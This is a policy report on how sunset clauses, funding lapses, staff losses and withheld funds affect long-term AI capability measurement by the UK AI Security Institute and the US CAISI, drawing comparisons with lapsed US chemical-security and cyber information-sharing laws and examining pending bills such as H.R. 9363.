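# Sunset clauses and long-term measurement in government AI evaluators

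## What government AI evaluators measure, and which measurements take years

A government AI evaluator is a public office that tests AI systems to find out what they can do and what harm they could cause. The two most prominent are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and a much smaller center inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore later set up similar offices. Neither the British nor the American office can license a model or order a company to withdraw one. Both produce measurements, some of which are of little use until someone has repeated them for several years.

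### Where the evaluators came from

The British office, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), grew out of a temporary taskforce. By AISI's account, one AI researcher worked in the government's technology department in June 2023, and within about a year the new team had more than 30 technical researchers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised the taskforce "a permanent footing". The technology secretary was slightly more cautious in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, writing to a House of Lords committee of "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023). That permanence rested on a government decision, which a later government could undo. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the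 AI Safety Institute*, stated its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025.

The American office has had three names. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST on 1 November 2023, to carry out duties under an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super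 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls the office CAISI in all three periods because most of its work was published under that name.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's current duties, which include unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks, assessments of foreign systems, and a search for hidden backdoors in those systems. CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact with the federal government on testing. According to NIST, a taskforce that CAISI leads had brought together more than ten agencies by May 2026.

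### What a test involves

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI's staff ran it on their own cloud servers and first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had configured it correctly. Then they ran benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In one, the model has to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

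PortBench, another benchmark, tests how well models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI wrote it and keeps it private so that developers can't train models on the answers. This precaution can affect how a model compares with others. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test of its own.

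For multi-step tasks, CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and a fixed budget, such as a million weighted tokens (units of text) or 300 messages. It tested the strongest American models with their system-level safeguards off to see the most they could do, and ran separate tests with safeguards on to see how easily a user could misuse them.

Small differences in how a test is set up can change the scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt format that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of software repairs, tend to be lower than other testers' results, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budget. Anyone comparing this year's score with last year's therefore also needs last year's settings.

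AISI uses a wider range of methods, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Besides automatically graded tasks, they include long written assignments such as laboratory protocols, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, "uplift" studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and randomized trials of how models affect their users. In most capability tests, AISI runs each task ten times per model.

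Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission. Closed models sit on the developer's servers, so testing them depends on the company's cooperation, which is voluntary in both countries. AISI sometimes gets access before public release, or to versions with different safeguards from the public ones. In return, the companies get expert criticism while they can still act on it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer) notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models list vulnerabilities found by AISI. OpenAI has lobbied for more money for CAISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), and Microsoft began working with AISI on high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. Companies are probably also more willing to cooperate because the testers cannot punish them. But no American company has a legal duty to act on CAISI's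 findings, and voluntary access can end without a change in the law.

### Three kinds of measurement

Evaluators use these tests for three kinds of work, which place very different demands on their office. The first is a one-off test before a release. The second is a benchmark time series, which records scores on the same or linked tests for successive AI systems. The third is a study of a slow-emerging risk, a harm that builds up gradually and that researchers can tell from noise only after repeated observation.

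| What must hold steady | One-off test before a release | Benchmark time series | Study of a slow-emerging risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A skilled team for some weeks | People who know how colleagues ran the earlier tests | One research group for years, or a careful handover |
| Test items | Free to change with each model | A core of unchanged tasks | The same questions, sampling method and outcome measures |
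| Access | One model, once | Each leading model in turn, on similar terms | Participants or usage data, round after round |
| Data archive | Helpful for comparison | Essential: scores, transcripts and settings of past runs | Essential: the first readings are the baseline |

A one-off test informs a decision that will be made soon. On 23 July 2026, the British and American offices published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model whose developer had announced that it would release the weights at the end of that month. This gave defenders about a week's notice before the planned release. If an evaluator closed for a year, that year's models would reach the public without its scrutiny, and testing them afterwards would be too late to inform those decisions. But an office that reopened with good staff could test the next model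 about as well as if it had never closed.

A gap in a time series makes the measurements before and after it less useful. AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. It found that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, while the length of cyber task that models could finish doubled roughly every eight months. At that pace, the length grows 2.8-fold in a year. If a year of measurements were missing, an analyst could draw a straight line across the gap but could not tell when during that year the trend had changed. AISI later found that this trend had changed and the doubling had become faster.

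To keep such a record comparable, evaluators have to limit which tests they use. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used only 70 of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks, "to enable historical comparisons". It found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Without the 2025 measurements, AISI could not have shown from its own data that the gap had narrowed. CAISI's chart of overall capability draws on 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including six that CAISI now labels historical. It keeps these because tests become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to separate them. On one of its mathematics tests, for example, all five models in the GLM-5.2 comparison scored between 97 and 100%. To continue the series, evaluators then have to link old and new tests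 statistically, which requires the old scores.

A revived office could largely fill the gap in its measurements of open-weight models. Their files stay the same, and AISI put the cost of a long run through a simulated network attack at about $46 for GLM-5.2. Closed models are harder to test later because companies update and retire them. For some models from before 2025, AISI tested later versions but plotted them at the original release date, and it warned that the chart may therefore understate the pace of improvement. A year's closure would create more such cases, mostly among the closed models that have so far led the field.

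Slow-emerging risks can take years to measure. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. This baseline can't show on its own whether dependence is growing. Repeating the survey a year later might not be enough either, because with two simple random samples of that size, a rise in daily use from 4% to 5% is within the margin of error. A second year of the same growth would put the total rise outside it. AISI also found that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, but a comparison with the next general election may have to wait until 2029.

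A missed year of a survey or long-running trial can't be rerun. Researchers can ask people in 2028 what they remember of 2027, but those answers are less reliable than ones given at the time, and researchers lose touch with trial participants. If the staff who hold the questionnaire, sampling plan and raw answers also leave, their successors may have to start again from a new baseline.

### The legal and budget terms

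Whether an office lasts long enough for such work depends on its legal authorization and its funding, which Congress handles separately. An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and defines what it may do. CAISI has none, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorization of appropriations sets how much money Congress may appropriate for a programme and for which years. The draft bill that FedScoop described would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but CAISI could not spend any of it until Congress also passed an appropriation, the law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. CAISI's appropriation is $10 million.

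A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 US assault weapons ban had a ten-year sunset clause and ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A lapse is a period when a legal authority or a body's funding has run out and the legislature has not renewed it. For example, funding lapses when a US fiscal year begins on 1 October without an appropriation, and offices shut.

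A body with a short legal or financial life may still be able to produce measurements whose value comes from long repetition. Legislatures can renew a law before it expires, and even a body with no end date can lose its money, staff or voice in any year.

### Survival of the office and survival of its capacity

CAISI lost two directors in 2026 but stayed open, so it would count as a success on a simple list of surviving institutions. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report from The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White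 House*, 2026). By November, ABC News was reporting further departures and no permanent leader, though some observers thought that closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and money.

CAISI's publication record is more mixed. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued. ABC News wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which overstates it. Besides the work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). NIST is also taking comments on CAISI's draft guide to uplift studies until 22 February 2027. But every model assessment on NIST's list since the June halt concerns a Chinese system, and American models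 appear in the GLM-5.2 assessment only for comparison.

Not publishing, losing staff and closing damage a long-term measurement in different ways. An office that tests without publishing can still build a series of results, though outsiders cannot check them until they are released. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested for two years, sharing results mainly within government and with AI companies, before releasing the trends all at once. When experienced staff leave, the old scores remain, but the knowledge of how to produce comparable new ones may be lost. Closure ends new measurements and puts the old ones at risk unless another institution takes over the archive.

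## How a public programme loses its legal authority or its money

A US public programme can stop working if its law expires, if Congress does not fund it, or if the executive branch removes its staff or withholds its funds. The expiry of an authorization of appropriations rarely stops a programme, although it appears to on paper.

### A sunset that ends the law: chemical security

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI) ran the programme and had classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk by 2023. Their owners had to meet 18 security standards. Inspectors visited every two years, and the agency checked workers' names against the federal terrorist watchlist.

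The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme ended despite broad support. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick Senate vote on 26 July 2023, and the programme's legal authority expired at the end of the next day. Paul argued that the rules burdened smaller firms and duplicated other federal programmes. The duplication claim had some basis, since the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found in 2021 that six of eight comparable programmes had some overlapping requirements.

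The inspectors noticed the lapse on the first day, although Paul had also predicted that "nobody will notice" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The agency cancelled their upcoming visits and told them they could no longer process reports or handle emails about the programme. About 100 inspectors kept their jobs and moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice service. The agency also closed the online portal used for watchlist checks, and owners no longer had to follow their security plans.

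After a month, the agency counted 160 missed inspections and 40 unfiled reports of sites' chemical holdings, according to the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023). After four months, Murray (2023), who led the agency's chemical-security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency no longer had an accurate national picture of where dangerous chemicals were. Murray estimated that sites had made access decisions about 36,000 people without a watchlist check. By six months, that estimate had reached 54,000 people, and more than 900 inspections had been missed, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*.

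These totals were largely calculated by multiplying the programme's earlier monthly rates by the months elapsed, so they show how much work stopped but don't measure the resulting danger. More than a third of past inspections had found a security gap, which suggests that hundreds of gaps went undetected. Watchlist matches were much rarer. The department later reported 13 among about 500,000 people checked, and at that rate 36,000 unchecked names would include about one.

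GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, shows the longer-term damage. GAO's auditors wanted to examine the old inspection data, but the agency no longer kept them in a readily accessible form. The auditors also judged the data not reliable enough, because nobody was maintaining them in a way that ensured their quality. New data had stopped arriving in 2023, and within about three years the existing records had become unusable for an audit. The agency never assessed how the lapse affected security, and its data can no longer be used to test Paul's prediction properly.

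Staff left some time after the law lapsed. In September 2024, 14 months after the lapse, 214 people still worked on chemical security, but a year later there were 52. The sunset was only part of the reason, because the Trump administration was shrinking the whole agency in 2025, but it made these jobs easier to cut. In April 2025, the agency gave inspectors advance notice that it planned to abolish their posts, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026) quotes a budget summary in which the department then proposed to cut $40 million and 178 posts, partly "due to the sunsetting" of the programme.

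Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One recalled that its contact at the agency had brought in police, firefighters and a neighbouring railway company when an illegal campfire spread to the plant's fence. New legislation could restore the inspectors' powers, but it would not restore that kind of local knowledge.

More than three years after the lapse, Congress has not revived the programme. The watchlist checks cost only about $500,000 a year, but officials say they have no explicit authority to restart them in their old form. GAO recommended that the agency offer voluntary checks instead, but the department disagreed, citing the lack of a legal framework.

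### A sunset followed by short extensions: the 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn the government and each other about computer attacks. It shields them from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and exempts what they share from public-disclosure rules. Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which took the dates from the cybersecurity agency's guidance.

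| Dates | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed for three days |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

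Congress put these extensions into stopgap funding bills, so the law now depends on the budget calendar. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest bill also moved the expiry dates of the Technology Modernization Fund and a federal network-defence programme.

Sharing information remained legal during the lapses, but a legal note on Mondaq explained that only information shared before the expiry stayed protected. Two weeks into the first lapse, industry sources told Axios that companies were sharing more slowly because they were consulting their lawyers more often (*Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved*, 2025). The legal uncertainty continued after the first extension, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse.

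A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange such warnings, had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Both accounts could be right if established members hesitated at first but kept sharing, while newcomers stayed away. But neither includes a count of warnings before and after the lapse, so the size of any effect is unknown.

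Rand Paul has again been the main obstacle to a long renewal of the information sharing law, this time as chairman of the Senate committee responsible. He wants any long renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In December 2025, negotiators left a renewal out of the annual defence bill, MeriTalk reported. The House has put a ten-year extension into this year's defence bill, but the Senate version has none, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. As of late November 2026, the law was still due to expire on 11 December. The repeated deadlines have given Paul bargaining power that he would not have had if the law were permanent.

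The lapse of the cyber law did less damage than the lapse of CFATS, partly because the cyber law was soon restored. Companies could also keep sharing information without the law's legal protection, whereas CFATS inspectors needed legal power to carry out inspections. An AI evaluator that tests models with their developers' consent is more like the companies, since it can work without such a power. If its law ended, a department might continue some testing under its general powers, as the cybersecurity agency did with ChemLock. That would be harder if the sunset abolished the office itself.

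### An authorization of appropriations that expires

Congress often creates an agency without an end date and separately authorizes funding for a few years. When that authorization expires, the law that created the agency remains in force, and the agency can keep operating if Congress continues to appropriate money.

When a funding authorization expires, usually nothing happens the next day. At the next budget round, the appropriations committees no longer have a current recommended amount, but they can still choose an amount themselves. Years later, the agency may be running on annual appropriations under an authorization that nobody has updated. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas, as one such agency.

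The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its latest count, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, on 28 August 2026. It found 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. CBO could link 512 of them to appropriations for that year, totalling $494 billion. Another 308 were due to expire during the year.

Critics call programmes that are funded after their authorization expires "zombie programs", and some critics overstate the number. RealClearInvestigations wrote that Congress funded 1,326 expired programmes in fiscal 2025, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could not determine how much money 869 of those had received, and some may have received none. The practice is still common and stable. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* lists 1,264 expired authorizations and links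 491 of them to $516 billion.

House Rule XXI is supposed to prevent appropriations for purposes that current law does not authorize. A member can object to such an appropriation, and the presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian. If the item breaks the rule, it is removed from the bill. In practice, the House usually waives the rule when it sets the terms of debate, before anyone can object. The Senate has a similar rule, and CBO notes that Congress has often suspended or waived such rules.

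The rules also apply only while Congress is considering a bill. Once an appropriation becomes law, the agency can normally spend it even if the authorization has expired. In a year without a waiver, opponents can use an expired authorization to try to strike a programme's funding from the bill, and a programme with few defenders would be the easiest to remove. Still, the CBO figures suggest that an end date on a funding authorization threatens a programme much less than an end date on the law itself. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a funding authorization with an end date.

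### A missed, late or reduced appropriation

An agency with a permanent legal mandate still has to stop most work if its appropriation runs out. The Antideficiency Act bars federal agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided, so managers send most staff home and keep only those whose work the law exempts, such as people protecting life and property. Congress missed the 1 October deadline in 2025, and the funding lapse lasted until 12 November (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

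A six-week closure would harm an AI evaluator's one-off tests more than its time series. AISI first measured a doubling time of eight months for the length of cyber tasks that models can finish, and at that rate the length grows by about 13% in six weeks. Analysts could easily bridge that gap in the series, but the office would miss any model released during the closure.

A stopgap law reopens the agency, generally at about the previous year's rate of spending and without permission to start new projects. Stopgap funding can last for months. President Trump did not sign the fiscal 2026 appropriation for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and therefore CAISI, until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. An office under a stopgap can repeat last year's tests, but it will struggle to hire for a new programme before its final budget is known.

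Cuts usually come with more warning, because the president's request reaches Congress months before the fiscal year starts. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $854 million for NIST, 54% less than the $1,847 million enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). For some smaller bodies, including the Marine Mammal Commission, the administration requested only enough money for an orderly closure. A request has no legal effect on its own. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Commerce Department 7% more than the year before.

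Congress can close a body by cutting its funding while leaving its legal mandate in place, as it did with the US Office of Technology Assessment. A smaller cut may make an agency's records less complete. Daniel told Roll Call that the cybersecurity agency was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST was adding context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogues, and he blamed lower "staffing and dollars" for both. He described clearer effects from these cuts than from the lapses of the 2015 law.

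### Dismissals, withheld funds and rescissions

The executive branch can disable an office while its legal mandate and appropriation remain in force. Dismissal is the fastest way. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days. An approved headcount also gives little protection. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the number of authorized chemical-security posts fell by only 8%, from 224 to 207, but the number of people working in them fell by 76%. Some of those who left had accepted the administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation.

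Agencies can also dismiss staff during a funding lapse. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security laid off 176 people in the first weeks of the 2025 shutdown, and that managers at the cybersecurity agency told others to take jobs elsewhere or leave the government. The shutdown ended in November, but reopening an agency does not automatically bring back people who were laid off or resigned.

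Withholding money is slower and harder for outsiders to see. After Congress passes an appropriation, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it to each agency in portions, a step called apportionment. OMB has 30 days to apportion the money. It can attach conditions or place money on an "unallocated" line that the agency cannot spend. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counted 164 fiscal 2026 appropriations with late apportionments and 167 apportionments that held money on unallocated lines.

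In the first month, withheld funding may look like an ordinary administrative delay. Later, the office has to postpone contracts and hiring, and any one-year money still uncommitted on 30 September expires. According to Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that regards the practice as unlawful, OMB delayed hundreds of millions of dollars for the Institute of Education Sciences until the funds expired in 2026. The institute runs the federal government's education research and statistics, so it depends on repeated measurement much as an AI evaluator does.

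The president can also propose a rescission, which asks Congress to cancel money it has already appropriated. The administration may withhold the money for a limited time while Congress considers the proposal. On 25 September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, President Trump proposed rescissions from 11 accounts, and OMB withheld the money. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the law does not permit the president to withhold funds past their expiry date. Courts and members of both parties have also found such withholding illegal, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. But GAO's opinion cannot itself release the money, and if an office misses a survey round or a model test, winning in court months later cannot recover it.

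### The routes compared

| Route | Warning time | Reversibility | Effect on staff | Effect on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset ends the law | Years, though renewal may stay uncertain until the last day | A new law restores the power but not the missed work. The cyber law returned within weeks; CFATS has not returned. | Can stay on other work at first, but become easier to cut | Compulsory collection stops at once; old records may decay |
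| Authorization of appropriations expires | Years | Little to reverse while appropriations continue | Usually none | Usually none |
| Missed or stopgap appropriation | Days or weeks | High once Congress passes the money | Sent home during a lapse; hiring slows under a stopgap | A short gap, and few new projects |
| Reduced or ended appropriation | Usually months | Congress can restore the money, but a closed office must rebuild | Job losses, up to the whole office | Fewer or thinner measurements; an archive without an owner if the office closes |
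| Dismissals | Often days | Courts or a later administration can reverse them, but people may not return | Immediate loss of experience | Records remain, but fewer people can interpret or extend them |
| Withheld or rescinded funds | Often none | High while the money is available, low after it expires | Delayed hiring, then job losses | Postponed or missed rounds of collection |

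## The legal and financial position of AI evaluators in 2026

CAISI currently has no sunset clause because no law establishes it. The Commerce Department could close it by its own decision. Four texts before Congress would put CAISI or a similar testing programme into law, and three of them would also set an end date for the evaluator.

### CAISI's money

Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less. In a letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) put NIST's total funding for AI research and measurement at $55 million, including CAISI's share. NIST therefore has other AI money that could pay for some testing if CAISI closed.

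CAISI also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their computer systems. With the loan, the center has about $15 million this year, Transformer reported, but a third of that is temporary. Agencies normally repay at least part of such loans, and repayment would take money from a later budget. The fund's legal authority also depends on the short extensions that have kept the 2015 cyber law in force.

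The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's appropriation to as much as $15 million, but that sum would also fund a grant programme for chip security, so model testing might get little of the extra $5 million. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, CAISI has to plan on roughly last year's funding.

### The halt in publication and the line to the White House

The administration stopped the release of CAISI's model assessments in June 2026. It could do so without asking Congress because no law requires CAISI to publish anything. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer found no explanation for the removal. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to ABC News.

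A later release could fill much of the gap in CAISI's public record on American models. It would do more lasting harm if officials published only the results that suited them, because outsiders could mistake a pattern in the releases for a trend in the models.

This worry grew in the autumn, when two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics in the story, which ABC News carried, feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though they cited no case where this had happened. But no statute sets CAISI's reporting line, so the administration can change it as easily as it stopped the reports.

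CAISI had also had too little access to the White House. Transformer reported that it was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Closer ties might get CAISI's results read but reduce outsiders' trust in them.

### What H.R. 9363 would order

The bill that has gone furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on 18 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

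The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, giving the office its fourth name. The center would test American and foreign systems, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and help NIST's laboratories write standards, but it would have no power to regulate.

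The bill's most important provision for a benchmark time series would require the center to run a research programme to "benchmark the capabilities and limitations of artificial intelligence systems over time". But the bill includes this work as part of defining which AI systems the center covers. NIST would have to publish that definition within 180 days and could then update it when the director saw fit. A director could cite the words "over time" to justify a long series, but could also do the minimum by arguing that the programme need only support the definition.

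Other parts of the bill support long-term measurement more firmly. The center would have a standing duty to assess trends in AI development and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department would also have to include such a comparison in a yearly report to two congressional committees, so Congress would receive one even if the center published nothing. However, the bill does not require the same tests each year.

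During the committee meeting, members adopted Representative George Whitesides's amendment, which would have the center track how well AI systems contribute to scientific breakthroughs (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). The amendment would also add autonomous AI research to the risks that the center can test under its agreements with developers. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the committee also adopted additions on standards for AI agents and research into how models reach their outputs.

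The bill would not reverse the halt in publication, because it says the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not require it. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) of 16 June, would have required the director to publish the center's standards and guidelines, but the replacement text dropped that duty. The bill would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would give the White House a formal route to the findings, while the Commerce Department would keep the power to appoint the director.

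#### Money and staff

H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call reported that he said nobody could yet know how much the center needed, and that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the number.

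Transformer attributed the low figure to a House rule that stops bills from allocating more to an agency than the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million, and the bill was already at that limit. The House spending bill for 2027 provides less than that.

The bill lets the center hire technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The Commerce Secretary may appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", but the same subsection also contains the power to hire the center's ordinary staff, so the limit would cover everyone if read literally. Congress probably means it to cover only the specially paid experts, since the heading mentions only them and NIST's founding law already has a similar limit. Obernolte proposed letting the center hire as many experts as it needed but withdrew that amendment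 as well.

#### The calendar

If the next Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 31 March 2027, NIST would have to set up the center by 30 May, find a director by 30 June and publish its definition of covered systems by 27 September. Fiscal 2027, the first year of authorized money, ends three days later. CAISI already exists, so its staff could keep testing during the changeover, but the bill has no provision for transferring their records or continuing their existing tests.

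The whole section, including its authorization of appropriations, would expire on 31 March 2032, halfway through the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The six-month mismatch looks like a drafting accident, and it would disappear if the president signed the bill on 30 September 2027.

The center could finish five yearly rounds of tests before the sunset if it ran the first full round in autumn 2027, but only four if that round slipped past March 2028. This would give it three or four year-on-year changes, which is enough to show a rapid rise in cyber skills, but a slow change in how people use AI could still be hard to tell from noise. The center could extend the series back in time by linking it to CAISI's older scores.

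NIST might still be able to test AI systems on 1 April 2032, with the sunset in effect. It has run CAISI since 2023 without a dedicated statute, and a separate section of its founding law already covers its work on AI. But the center would lose its special hiring power, and officials could treat the expiry as an instruction to close it. Measurement would also no longer be a legal duty, so leaders with other priorities could choose not to do it.

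### Developers' records after the sunset

The protections for information that developers give the center would also end on the sunset date, because they are in the section that would expire. H.R. 9363 exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It bars the center from publishing the information without the developer's consent, and bars any government in the United States from using it to regulate the activity concerned.

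Other laws would still keep much of this information secret. The Freedom of Information Act has a permanent exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers business information that the owner keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Both laws would probably protect a developer's model weights, unreleased prompts and security details. Classification rules would continue to protect classified records.

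These laws are less convenient for a developer than a blanket exemption because the agency has to decide, document by document, what counts as commercial and confidential, and a requester can challenge the decision in court. The evaluator's own test scores are harder to classify because the developer did not supply them. H.R. 9363 has a similar limit, since it protects information that a company provides but has no specific provision for results that the government produces.

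No general law duplicates the ban on regulatory use, so after the sunset a regulator that lawfully obtained a developer's file could use it. The 2015 cyber law kept protecting information shared before it expired, but the bill has no such clause for records the center received before the sunset. A court might decide that the old promises still held, but companies' lawyers could not count on it. A developer sharing details of its safeguards in 2028 would have to consider what a regulator might do with them in 2033.

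That could make companies more guarded as the expiry date approached. It probably would not end cooperation, because developers have worked with CAISI for years without the bill's protections. Most of the information lost would be what companies would share only with a firm promise that it could not lead to regulation.

### Three other designs

In early June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would give CAISI $100 million a year, five times as much as H.R. 9363, but would end the center three years after enactment. The draft does not limit expert hires to 15 and would delete the limit in NIST's founding law.

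The Great American AI Act draft would also make the center less dependent on yearly appropriations. Appropriated money would stay available until spent. The director could charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors the center licenses, and spend the proceeds without further approval from Congress. Both provisions would help the center operate through a government shutdown or a late budget. But the fee power and the account that holds the money would expire after three years, along with the rest of the section that creates them.

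The draft gives CAISI 27 numbered or lettered duties, from licensing auditors to keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. One is to monitor overall trends in AI progress, but the larger budget would have to cover all 27. The sunset clause covers only the section on CAISI, and developers' transparency duties are in a separate section. Unless another clause ended those duties too, developers could still have to report to CAISI after it no longer existed.

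The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

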